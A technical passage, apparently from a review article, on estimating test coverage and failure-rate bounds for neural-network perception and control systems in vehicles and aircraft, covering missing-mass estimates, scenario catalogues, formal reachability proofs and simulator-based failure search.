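If 300 types occur once each in 10,000 scenes, the estimated missing mass is 3 per cent. Each of those 300 scenes has a type that does not occur among the other 9,999, so 3 per cent of scenes are new relative to the rest. A type with probability p contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of N₁/n, which is almost the same when p is small.

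The standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of types that occur twice. With N₂ = 75, it is 0.21 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2.6 to 3.4 per cent.

The estimate does not reveal how many types are missing. The 300 single occurrences could come from about 990 types with a probability of 0.005 per cent each, of which 600 have not yet occurred. They could also come from 3 million types with a probability of one in 100 million each, nearly all of them still unseen. The missing mass is 3 per cent in both cases. The number of types seen twice helps to tell these cases apart, since it would be about 75 in the first and almost certainly zero in the second. An estimate by the statistician Anne Chao uses this difference:

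missing types ≥ N₁² / (2N₂), approximately.

With N₂ = 75 this gives at least 600. There is no corresponding upper limit, because adding a million types with negligible probability would leave the sample unchanged. Data can therefore support a claim that the missing types have little total probability, but not that there are few of them.

Missing mass is the share of operation made up of unseen types, here about 3 per cent, and not the rate at which the detector fails. If the detector passed all 10,000 scenes, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 0.03 per cent on its overall failure rate, which includes failures in unseen types. Since those types make up about 3 per cent of operation, the corresponding bound on the failure rate within them is about 1 per cent. Applying the rule to the 300 scenes whose types occur only once gives the same figure, 3/300. The argument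 does not hold if the developer trained the detector on these scenes, or chose them to fill a grid instead of drawing them from operation.

### How many draws fill a grid

The coupon collector's problem asks how many random draws it takes to collect every type at least once. When N cells are equally likely and j of them are still empty, each draw has a j/N chance of filling an empty one, so the average wait is N/j draws. Adding the waits gives

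expected draws = N · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) ≈ N · (ln N + 0.577).

The reduced VerticalCAS grid, which leaves out the combinations its constraints exclude, has 76,416 cells. If the cells were equally likely, filling them all would take an average of 76,416 × 11.82, or about 0.9 million, independent draws. Filling the last empty cell would take an average of 76,416 of those draws. To be 95 per cent sure of filling every cell, the developer would need about 1.09 million draws.

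If Stefani and colleagues' 1.97 million rows had been drawn independently and evenly across the cells, the chance of leaving even one cell empty would have been about one in two million. The rows filled only 2,001 cells, about as many as 2,030 such draws would have filled.

One reason is that the rows are correlated, since many come from the same encounter. The cells are also far from equally likely, because the simulated encounters start from a limited range of situations and the aircraft then follow similar manoeuvres.

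More simulations of the same design help if correlation is the main problem, but they cannot reach cells that the design never visits. The developer can tell the two problems apart by counting how many encounters, rather than rows, each cell occurs in. If many of the 2,001 cells occur in only one encounter, further encounters will probably fill new cells. If nearly all of them occur in dozens of encounters, the developer needs new starting conditions.

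### How many samples each cell needs

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate in a cell is below 1 per cent, the developer needs 299 samples without a failure, since 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. Doing this for all 76,416 cells takes about 22.8 million samples.

| Upper bound on the failure rate in a cell | Failure-free samples per cell | Pedestrian detector (540 cells) | VerticalCAS (76,416 cells) |
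|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20 | 10,800 | 1.5 million |
| 5% | 59 | 31,860 | 4.5 million |
| 1% | 299 | 161,460 | 22.8 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.6 million | 229 million |

With the minimum of 20 samples per cell used in earlier examples, a cell could therefore still have a failure rate of up to 14 per cent even if all 20 pass. If one sample fails, the developer needs 473 samples instead of 299 to establish the 1 per cent bound.

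Even 22.8 million samples do not show that every cell meets the limit. Each cell has a 5 per cent risk of error, so if the failure rate were exactly 1 per cent everywhere, about 3,800 cells would still pass. For 95 per cent confidence in all the cells at once, the developer can divide the 5 per cent by the number of cells, which raises the requirement to 1,417 samples per cell, or about 108 million in total. A simulator for VerticalCAS might generate that many, but it is impractical to photograph 1,417 different pedestrians in each of thousands of road conditions.

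Checking a claimed failure rate precisely takes even more samples. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* calculates that verifying a rate of 5 per cent to within half a percentage point takes 9,326 tests in one cell, of which at most 513 may fail. The calculation accepts a 20 per cent risk of error in either direction, which is high for a safety claim. Repeating these tests for each of the pedestrian detector's 540 cells would take about 5 million tests.

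The paper accepts that this is too many for a whole ODD and recommends dividing a fixed number of tests among the cells to get the best overall estimate. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of tests in a cell proportional to

φ · √(μ(1 − μ)),

where φ is the cell's expected share of operation and μ its failure rate. The paper's formula omits the square root, which gives too many tests to cells with high failure rates. Suppose, as before, that the pedestrian detector misses 10 per cent of people on unlit nights, which make up 5 per cent of encounters, and 1 per cent elsewhere. The standard rule assigns 137 of 1,000 tests to unlit nights, while the printed formula assigns 324. The difference hardly affects the standard error of the overall rate, which is 0.35 points in one case and 0.37 in the other.

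### When a scenario catalogue is complete

Car developers often count types of scenario, such as a cut-in or emergency braking, instead of cells. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, proposed a rule for deciding when to stop collecting scenarios. They sort recorded scenarios into types, calculate each type's frequency and add an imaginary type with probability p_new. They then simulate random draws to find how many samples it takes to see every type, including the imaginary one, with a chosen probability. If the recordings contain more samples than that, the developer can stop.

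One of their invented motorway catalogues has 45 types from 50,000 samples. With p_new = 0.0001 and a probability of 99 per cent, the simulated requirement is 46,561 samples, so collection can end. Lowering p_new to 0.00001 raises the requirement to 512,982, so collection has to continue.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They trained an autoencoder to sort three-second scenarios into categories. The table gives the number of samples needed for a probability of 95 per cent.

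| Catalogue | Types | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues, motorway | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 |
| Hauer and colleagues, motorway | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 |
| Hauer and colleagues, city | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 |
| Roßberg and colleagues | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 |
| Roßberg and colleagues | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 |
| Roßberg and colleagues | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 |

Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types does not seem to matter, while Roßberg and colleagues found that more categories require more data. Both results follow from the rule of three. Seeing a type with probability 0.001 takes about 3/0.001 = 3,000 draws, whatever other types exist. The simulation needs more draws only if it must also find known types rarer than p_new, as in the city catalogue, where fifteen types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005.

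The same explanation fits the highD results. A category with only one of the 9,841 training scenarios has a probability of about 0.0001, and finding it again takes about 29,500 draws. One such category would account for the jump to 29,986, and two would account for 35,773. These extra draws are a poor guide to how much more data to collect, because they are spent finding types the developer has already seen. Many categories with a single scenario would be a warning sign, but the Good-Turing estimate measures that directly.

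Roßberg and colleagues call their figures approximate because they ran 100,000 simulations instead of the trillions required by their formula. This probably had little effect on accuracy, because they seem to have set the error limit at 0.01 samples. Hauer and colleagues allowed an error of 1 per cent of the mean, for which tens of thousands of simulations are enough.

A more serious problem is that the autoencoder assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category. If a car drove the wrong way down the motorway, the model would put it in one of the 253 categories, so the developer would never record a new type. The data also contain about equal numbers of lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and scenarios without a lane change, so the category frequencies do not match those in traffic.

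The stopping rule makes it unlikely that any single type with probability p_new or more is missing, but it does not show that the catalogue is complete. With p_new = 0.0001, a thousand missing types, each half as likely as p_new, would together make up 5 per cent of driving. The developer can get a stronger result by freezing the catalogue and drawing 30,000 fresh samples. If none of them contains a type missing from the catalogue, all missing types together have a probability below 0.0001.

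Hauer and colleagues also warn that more recordings from the flatlands are unlikely to reveal scenarios common in the mountains. Three of their four catalogues are fictional, and the fourth uses six types that researchers defined by hand. The paper therefore demonstrates the calculation but provides little evidence about how many scenario types real traffic contains.

### Coverage of a scenario database

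de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, measured both kinds of coverage introduced earlier, Type I for the ODD and Type II for the recorded data. They also used highD, which covers more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six places. From it they extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories.

For Type I coverage, they described each scenario with some of 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n the number required, then

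tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories).

Coverage was 100 per cent with n = 10. The rarest of the 180 combinations occurred 12 times, so any n above 12 would have left gaps. With n = 100, the published counts give 96.6 per cent. None of the 18 tags concerns weather or light, so a database with no rain or darkness could reach the same score.

Their Type II measures show how much of the recording the ten categories cover. About 75 per cent of all moments fell within at least one scenario. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised this to 100 per cent. Another measure is the percentage of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. It reached 100 per cent only for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane and was much lower for adjacent lanes.

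An engineer can see from these gaps which categories to add. But the percentages are easy to inflate. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two broad categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would cover every moment. False detections of scenarios also raise the percentages.

Neither type of coverage estimates what the recordings lack, and the 2024 paper leaves measuring completeness to future work. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that completeness was the least discussed of six kinds of scenario metric and had no agreed definition. They call a scenario complete if its description contains all the necessary details, so a catalogue of complete scenarios can still be missing scenarios.

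### A stopping rule for obstacle images

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) adapts the coupon collector's problem to a perception system that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. It proposes dividing the images that the network labels as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing along the way.

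The tester then draws images of real obstacles at random from a large database until every class has appeared. The tester assumes that the network misses one more group of obstacles and calculates how many further images are needed to find it. If the tester finds no such group in those images, the tester concludes that the classes are complete at the chosen confidence level. If many images fit no class, the developer has to retrain the network, determine new classes and start again.

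Gleirscher and colleagues present this as an alternative to estimating the error rate from a plain random sample, which they consider impractical for very small rates. They cite a calculation that estimating an error rate of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹³ samples. But finding an obstacle group with that probability would still take about 3 × 10¹² draws, however the tester classifies the other images. The classes might help explain errors, but they don't make rare errors easier to find.

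The paper describes the method but reports no test run. A separate technical report by Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, covers such error estimates at more length. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* discusses a paper Peleska supplied that demonstrates this approach on handwritten digits. The outline expresses doubt that there are enough labelled data for more complex images, or that the classes would remain manageable.

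The train study also shows how much can depend on an assumption of independence. Each detection module has two channels, and Gleirscher and colleagues calculate that it misses 0.16 per cent of obstacles. The train combines three modules and brakes unless they agree, so all three have to miss an obstacle for it to go unnoticed. With independent modules and two obstacles a day, the rate of missed obstacles is

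(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

far below the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷. Now suppose that one obstacle in 10,000 is so unusual that all three modules miss it. The rate would be at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 83 times the tolerable rate. To rule this out with a direct test, the developer would need about 2.5 million independent obstacle images that the combined system handles without a miss.

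### Mileage arguments

The best-known use of the rule of three is *Driving to Safety* by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, published in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated fleet is no worse, it has to drive

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

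That distance is now achievable. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported driving 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. If there had been no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 2.4 per 100 million miles, a little over twice the human rate.

A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Safer roads require longer distances because the human death rate used for comparison is lower, and Hauer and colleagues cite 6.61 billion kilometres for German motorways.

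Simulation reduces the cost per mile but has not made the required amount of testing feasible. The 2019 paper *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converted the required distance into a number of scenarios and found that developers would need about ten times as many as they could feasibly simulate. Computing has become cheaper since then, so the factor of ten is out of date, but a simulator still can't produce kinds of situations that its developers left out.

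### When the assumptions fail

If scenes come in groups of m and any two results from the same group have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent scenes is the sample size divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose 10,000 scenes come from 100 drives of 100 scenes each, with a correlation of 0.3. They are worth about 326 independent scenes, so the rule of three gives a bound of 0.92 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent if all 10,000 were independent.

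Correlation can distort the Good-Turing estimate even more. If the camera had recorded each of the 300 rare types in five successive frames, no type would occur exactly once, so the estimated missing mass would be zero.

A bound on the failure rate is guaranteed only if the environment stays as it was when the developer collected the sample. If a new kind of electric scooter appears in 0.1 per cent of future scenes, 10,000 failure-free scenes from before its arrival can't rule out that the detector misses every such scooter, so the bound rises from 0.03 to about 0.13 per cent. In general, the developer has to add the total variation distance between the test conditions and future operation to the bound. That distance was 0.16 in the rain and night example, so the bound would exceed 16 per cent however many tests the detector passed. Weighting the results could reduce the added amount for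 known differences, but not for rainy nights, which the data did not contain at all.

**Fixed software.** A failure rate applies to only one version of the software, unlike the missing mass, which depends on the world. If the developer corrects the detector after three failures and runs the same 10,000 scenes again, zero failures do not justify a bound of 0.03 per cent, because the developer made the correction in response to those scenes. A valid bound for the new version requires a fresh sample. A fleet's total mileage has a similar weakness, because the vehicles receive software updates while they accumulate it.

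Old recordings are even less useful when the vehicle's behaviour changes what happens next. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which a car moves into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. A later version that keeps a larger distance may not change lane at all, so the same starting situation no longer tests a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that reusing recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs new test cases. The problem is smaller for the pedestrian detector alone, since a new version can process the same images, but the car's driving still affects which images its camera captures.

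### A heavy tail of rare situations

A distribution of situations has a heavy tail if very many rare kinds together make up a substantial share of the probability. In an invented example with infinitely many kinds, the kth most common kind has a probability of about 0.61/k², so the most common has 61 per cent, the second about 15 per cent and the third about 7 per cent. After n independent scenes, the expected number of kinds seen is about 1.38 · √n and the expected missing mass is about 0.69/√n. The table compares these figures with those for the pedestrian detector's 540 cells if all the cells were equally likely.

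| Independent scenes | Missing mass, 540 equal cells | Missing mass, heavy tail | Kinds seen, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 2.2% | 43 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001% | 0.69% | 138 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.069% | 1,380 |

With equal cells, missing mass is large at first and then disappears quickly. With the heavy tail, it starts lower, but reducing it by a factor of ten always takes a hundred times as much data. The coupon collector's formula does not apply here, because a finite sample can't contain an infinite number of kinds. The Good-Turing estimate still works, because it does not assume a particular number of kinds.

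A developer can look for such a tail by plotting the number of kinds seen against the number of scenes, both on logarithmic scales. The curve flattens if the list is nearly complete. In the invented example, it keeps rising with a slope of one half. A developer who had recorded a million scenes and resolved every problem in them would therefore find about 570 new kinds in the next million.

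## Covering whole regions by proof, and covering learned controllers

A sample of any size leaves gaps between its points. Formal verification closes these gaps by proving that a network's output is acceptable for every input in a cell. It works best for networks with few inputs. If the network controls a vehicle, the proof also needs a model of how the vehicle moves, because each action changes what the network receives next.

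### Bounding the output over a whole cell

Many networks consist of units that output zero if their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, written relu(z) = max(0, z). Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5).

Suppose the developer has to prove that y never exceeds 0.8. A verifier passes the whole range of x through the network instead of single values. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. The upper bound of 1 is correct but too loose, because it combines the first unit's highest value with the second unit's lowest, and these occur at different values of x. The verifier then splits the range and recomputes the bounds for each part.

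| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | Bound on y | Proves y ≤ 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | No, split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | No, split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Yes |

Three pieces are enough to prove the limit for every x. Better tools need fewer splits because they track how the units depend on the same input. For example, when x is above 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

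A verifier can prove that a cell stays within the limit, find a counterexample (an input that breaks the limit), or run out of time and leave the cell unresolved. Unlike the Lipschitz argument, this approach doesn't need one constant for the whole network, but it too scales badly with the number of inputs. Splitting each input's range in two gives 8 pieces for three inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ for an image of 128 pixels.

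Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, used such a tool on an early version of VerticalCAS, which had nine four-input networks, one for each previous advisory. They searched for cases where a network issues an advisory that no later advisory could make safe, although a safe alternative exists. The tool answered 42,032 queries in 11 hours on nine processor threads and found 3,957 counterexamples, or 9.4 per cent of the queries (the paper prints 9.14). Some of these may be harmless, because the researchers drew the boundaries of the unsafe regions cautiously. But if the tool found no counterexample in a region, none exists there.

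### Why one safe step is not enough

Checking single outputs does not prove that a controller is safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe a rule that the system must command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network can obey this rule and still cause a collision, because the outcome depends on how the aircraft responds and what the network advises a second later. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that verification tools give guarantees for a single instant, which researchers extend over time with a model of the system's dynamics.

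For a controller, coverage therefore concerns trajectories (sequences of states) as well as single states. A system that chooses one of five turn advisories every second for 80 seconds has about 10⁵⁶ possible sequences of advisories, far too many to test one by one.

The controller's actions also determine which inputs the network receives. A small error can take a vehicle into states that the training data do not contain, where the network may make larger errors. The controller then causes distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those in use.

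The following example uses the aircraft model and steering rule from Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. An aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second. A network estimates its distance p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees from a camera image, and the steering angle in degrees is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

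In each time step Δt, position changes by 5 · Δt · sin θ and heading by Δt · tan φ (converted to degrees).

Suppose the pilot who recorded the training images never strayed more than 1 metre from the centreline. Within this strip, the network estimates position correctly but always overestimates the heading by 3 degrees, which makes the steering angle wrong by 1.3 degrees (0.44 × 3). Every test image from the pilot's recordings would show the same small error.

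When the network steers, the aircraft leaves the strip after about 7 seconds. If the network still estimated position correctly there, the aircraft would settle harmlessly 1.8 metres from the centreline. But suppose the network was never trained on images from outside the strip and outputs a distance of 1 metre for all of them. The position correction then stays at 0.74 degrees, too small to cancel the 1.3-degree error. The aircraft settles on a heading 1.3 degrees away from the centreline and drifts outwards at 11.5 centimetres a second. It reaches the runway edge, 10 metres from the centreline, about 85 seconds after the start.

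Test data that covered all the pilot's recordings could not reveal this failure. The developer needs images from positions that a careful pilot avoids. A simulator can supply them by placing the aircraft there, as Katz and colleagues did when they collected images up to 11 metres from the centreline.

### Following all trajectories at once

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined bounds on the network with a model of the aircraft. Their method, known as reachability analysis, has four steps:

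1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell, use a verifier to find all the advisories the network could issue anywhere in it.
3. For each of these advisories, calculate the region that the aircraft could reach one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until a near mid-air collision becomes reachable or the set of marked cells stops changing.

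Suppose an intruder in level flight is 200 to 220 feet above an aircraft that is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second, and the only possible advisory is to descend. If the aircraft accelerates downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared, one second later the intruder will be 204.1 to 226.1 feet above it, and the aircraft will be descending at 10.2 to 12.2 feet per second. Every cell that overlaps this region counts as reachable. These cells therefore include every state the aircraft can reach, but also some it can't.

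Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to new VerticalCAS networks and to HorizontalCAS, which advises turns.

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 3 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Verifier queries | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Computing time for the queries | 5.54 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |
| Result with the strictest aircraft model | Proved safe | Proved safe |

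The VerticalCAS proof covers every point in all 653,600 cells, whereas most cells in the sampling study by Stefani and colleagues contained no data. Both studies assume that the intruder flies level, but Julian and Kochenderfer verified the networks for all nine previous advisories. Adding the intruder's vertical rate as a fourth input with 43 ranges would increase the number of cells to about 28 million, and verifying them would take roughly 240 CPU-hours at the same speed. A fifth input with 43 ranges would increase the time to about 10,000 CPU-hours.

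The proofs depend heavily on the model of the aircraft. The VerticalCAS result still held when the aircraft's acceleration differed from the assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. With a three-second pilot delay, the analysis could no longer rule out near collisions, because the networks might keep reversing their advice. A rule against repeated reversals restored the proof. For HorizontalCAS, position errors of up to 5 per cent made the queries take about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. A failed proof does not mean the system is unsafe, since the near collision may be in a state the aircraft cannot reach.

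Other studies found real failures in similar systems. Bak and Tran examined an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, working backwards from collisions to see whether a normal encounter could lead to them. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories and an intruder flying straight. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) found that a vertical collision-avoidance network could unsafely switch from advising a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute to advising a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute.

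### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Verifying a controller that uses a camera requires a mathematical description of every image the camera could produce in a given state. No such description exists for real scenes, so in the taxiing study, Katz and colleagues trained a network as a substitute.

The controller reads greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, so it has 128 inputs. Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 of these images in a flight simulator, along a 200-metre section of one runway, and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has two competing networks. The generator produces images, and the other network is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, and two latent variables for differences between images of the same state, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

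Verifiers at the time had difficulty with this type of generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate it and connected its output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, so they could divide position and heading into 128 ranges each and analyse the resulting 16,384 cells as in the collision-avoidance study.

The analysis proved that an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. It was inconclusive for some cells near the runway's edge in which the aircraft points outwards. It also proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

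The first result covers every starting state in the cells that passed and every sequence of images the smaller generator can make with both latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. It assumes that the aircraft moves exactly as the equations describe. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of the latent variables from −1 to 1 because the generator often produced faulty images near those limits.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which excludes wet runways and long shadows if the generator can't produce them. It does not show that the controller is safe with a real camera, or even with every image from the flight simulator. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

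They also measured how well the generator covers its training data by finding the closest image it can produce to each training image. This exposed a fault in another version of the generator, which left out large parts of the centreline dashes. A proof based on that version could have been mathematically correct but would have covered fewer of the images that matter. Like other coverage metrics based on generative models, the measure cannot detect conditions missing from the training data. A small distance also does not extend the proof to a training image unless the developer proves that the controller responds safely to every image within that distance.

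### How far the method has scaled

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) analysed several time steps together before rounding the result to whole cells, so fewer states were wrongly counted as reachable. For the taxiing aircraft, this cut the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240.

They also studied a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, using 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres a second into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres a second. The controller acts 20 times a second, so a car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step. But if the car might cross into the next cell, the analysis counts that whole cell as reachable. After about five seconds, the analysis can therefore have a nearly stationary car travel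 60 metres and hit the obstacle, although the car could have moved at most 1.5 metres in that time.

Cai and colleagues could prove no cells safe when they analysed one step at a time, but proved 2,669 safe when they analysed three at a time. They found collisions in simulations from another 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 (39 per cent) were inconclusive. Slowing the controller to five actions a second made it easier to verify, leaving only 3.5 per cent of cells inconclusive, but the car collided slightly more often.

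Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett settled all 10,000 cells of the greyscale problem in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026). They first simulated 5,000 random starting points in every cell to look for collisions. If they found none, they tried to prove the cell safe by working forwards from it and, where that failed, by combining this with a calculation backwards from a collision. The last fifth of the cells took 880 of the 1,043 GPU hours.

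For a colour version of the braking problem, they also replaced the GAN with a "world model", a generator whose only latent variable is the height of the sun. This variable is a physical quantity, unlike a GAN's latent variables, so a proof for the model applies to a stated range of sun heights.

| Study | Numbers per image | State + latent variables | Safe cells | Cells with a collision | Open cells |
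|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, greyscale | 1,024 | 2 + 4 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, greyscale | 1,024 | 2 + 4 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour | 3,072 | 2 + 1 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the collisions provide little information about the network. A rough calculation shows that, at the study's maximum braking of 7.93 metres per second squared, about 3,300 of the cells contain starting points from which no controller could stop in time. One failing point marks the whole cell as unsafe.

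The greyscale result is complete, but it applies to a poor generator. The GAN's images scored only 0.449 for structural similarity to simulated camera frames, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues found that the GAN reproduced the scene's average brightness but lost its structure. The colour world model scored 0.823, but it learned from frames of one simulated town and varies only the sun's height, so the proof does not cover rain or other traffic. A 2025 method by Geng and colleagues produces only one image for each state, which is easier to verify but leaves out such variation entirely.

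Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee links their generator to a real camera. They do not claim that the proofs account for all rounding errors in the verification software.

The size of the perception network is another obstacle. For the colour problem, Akinwande and colleagues used a small convolutional network because verifiers handle attention layers, which are common in newer vision models, less efficiently. In 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with a much larger attention network. But the attention network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional network.

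These images are also tiny. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains 2,025 times as many numbers as the largest images in the table. If such an image were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a person 80 metres away would be less than one pixel high. A generator for the pedestrian detector would also need latent variables for clothing, posture and background, which would enlarge the space to verify.

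### Training coverage for trajectory planners

A trajectory planner calculates the path a car should follow, often from a map and a list of nearby objects rather than an image. No comparable proof exists for a large learned planner in traffic, but a developer can check whether the training data contain situations like the current one. *What Did I Learn?*, from October 2025, tests a method for this.

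The method represents each moment of a recorded drive as a graph of lanes, crossings and road users. It then searches the graph for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection, entering a roundabout or having a vehicle ahead. If c(s) training scenes contain the same combination of patterns as scene s, and the developer considers n examples sufficient, then

coverage(s) = min(n, c(s)) ÷ n,

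competence(s) = coverage(s) · (1 − complexity(s)).

Complexity ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the variety of objects, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of other traffic. One of the most complex combinations, an intersection with vehicles ahead and behind, occurred 1,518 times in the training data. With n = 2,000, its coverage is 0.76. If its complexity is 0.55, about the highest value in the study, its competence is 0.34.

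The researchers trained a planner on 179,144 scenes from Singapore and tested it on data from Boston. Higher competence scores were associated with smaller errors, but the correlations were only between −0.087 and −0.103, so the scores account for about 1 per cent of the variation in errors. The share of planned paths that ended more than 2 metres from the recorded one rose from the lowest competence scores to the middle ones.

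One reason may be that the patterns leave out important differences. Traffic drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, but none of the nine patterns includes this. A Boston intersection can therefore count as well covered even if the oncoming traffic in the training scenes was on the other side. The patterns also describe single moments, so they cannot distinguish a car ahead that is braking from one that is pulling away. The researchers suggest adding more context and whole driving scenarios.

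The test also had the limitation illustrated by the taxiing aircraft. It compared the planned paths with the paths human drivers had taken, but the planner never controlled a car. Even if a planned path ran slightly wide, the next recorded scene started from the human driver's position, so the test could not show whether such errors would lead the car into situations missing from the training data.

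## Finding gaps before and after release

For a camera system on public roads, samples and proofs leave part of the ODD unexamined, so developers also look for gaps directly. Before release, they search for failures in a simulator and generate images for empty cells. After release, they monitor the conditions the vehicle encounters and investigate what goes wrong.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

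Search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. For the pedestrian detector, a developer might look for scenes in which a car at 50 km/h detects a person too late to stop. The loop could run as follows:

1. Choose the settings to vary, such as rain rate, sun height and the share of the body hidden, and keep them within the ODD.
2. Define a score that measures how close a test came to failing. Here it is the distance at which the network first detects the pedestrian, minus the 21 metres the car needs to stop.
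3. Run a first batch of tests with random settings.
4. Keep the tests with the lowest scores, change their settings slightly and run them again.
5. Repeat step 4 until a score falls below zero or the computing budget runs out.
6. Replay each failure to check that the scene is physically possible and that a fault in the simulator did not cause the error.

The table shows how such a search might progress, with invented results.

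| Test | Rain | Sun height | Body hidden | First detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score in the random batch | 6 mm/h | 12° | 30% | 44 m | 23 m |
| After one round of changes | 6 mm/h | 6° | 45% | 31 m | 10 m |
| After two rounds | 7 mm/h | 5° | 60% | 19 m | −2 m |

In the last test, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 18 km/h. The search found this scene because the score fell gradually across the tests leading to it. If the developer had recorded only passes and failures, the first two tests would have looked equally good and given the search no direction.

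A search that finds no failure does not establish coverage, because it concentrates tests where scores are low, so 10,000 runs might fall in only 30 of the 540 cells. It can also miss a failure surrounded by normal scores, for example if the detector fails to detect one raincoat pattern at one distance. If such failures make up a millionth of the possible settings, even 10,000 random runs would have a 1 per cent chance of hitting one. A score based on late detection also won't lead the search to false alarms, such as braking for a mannequin.

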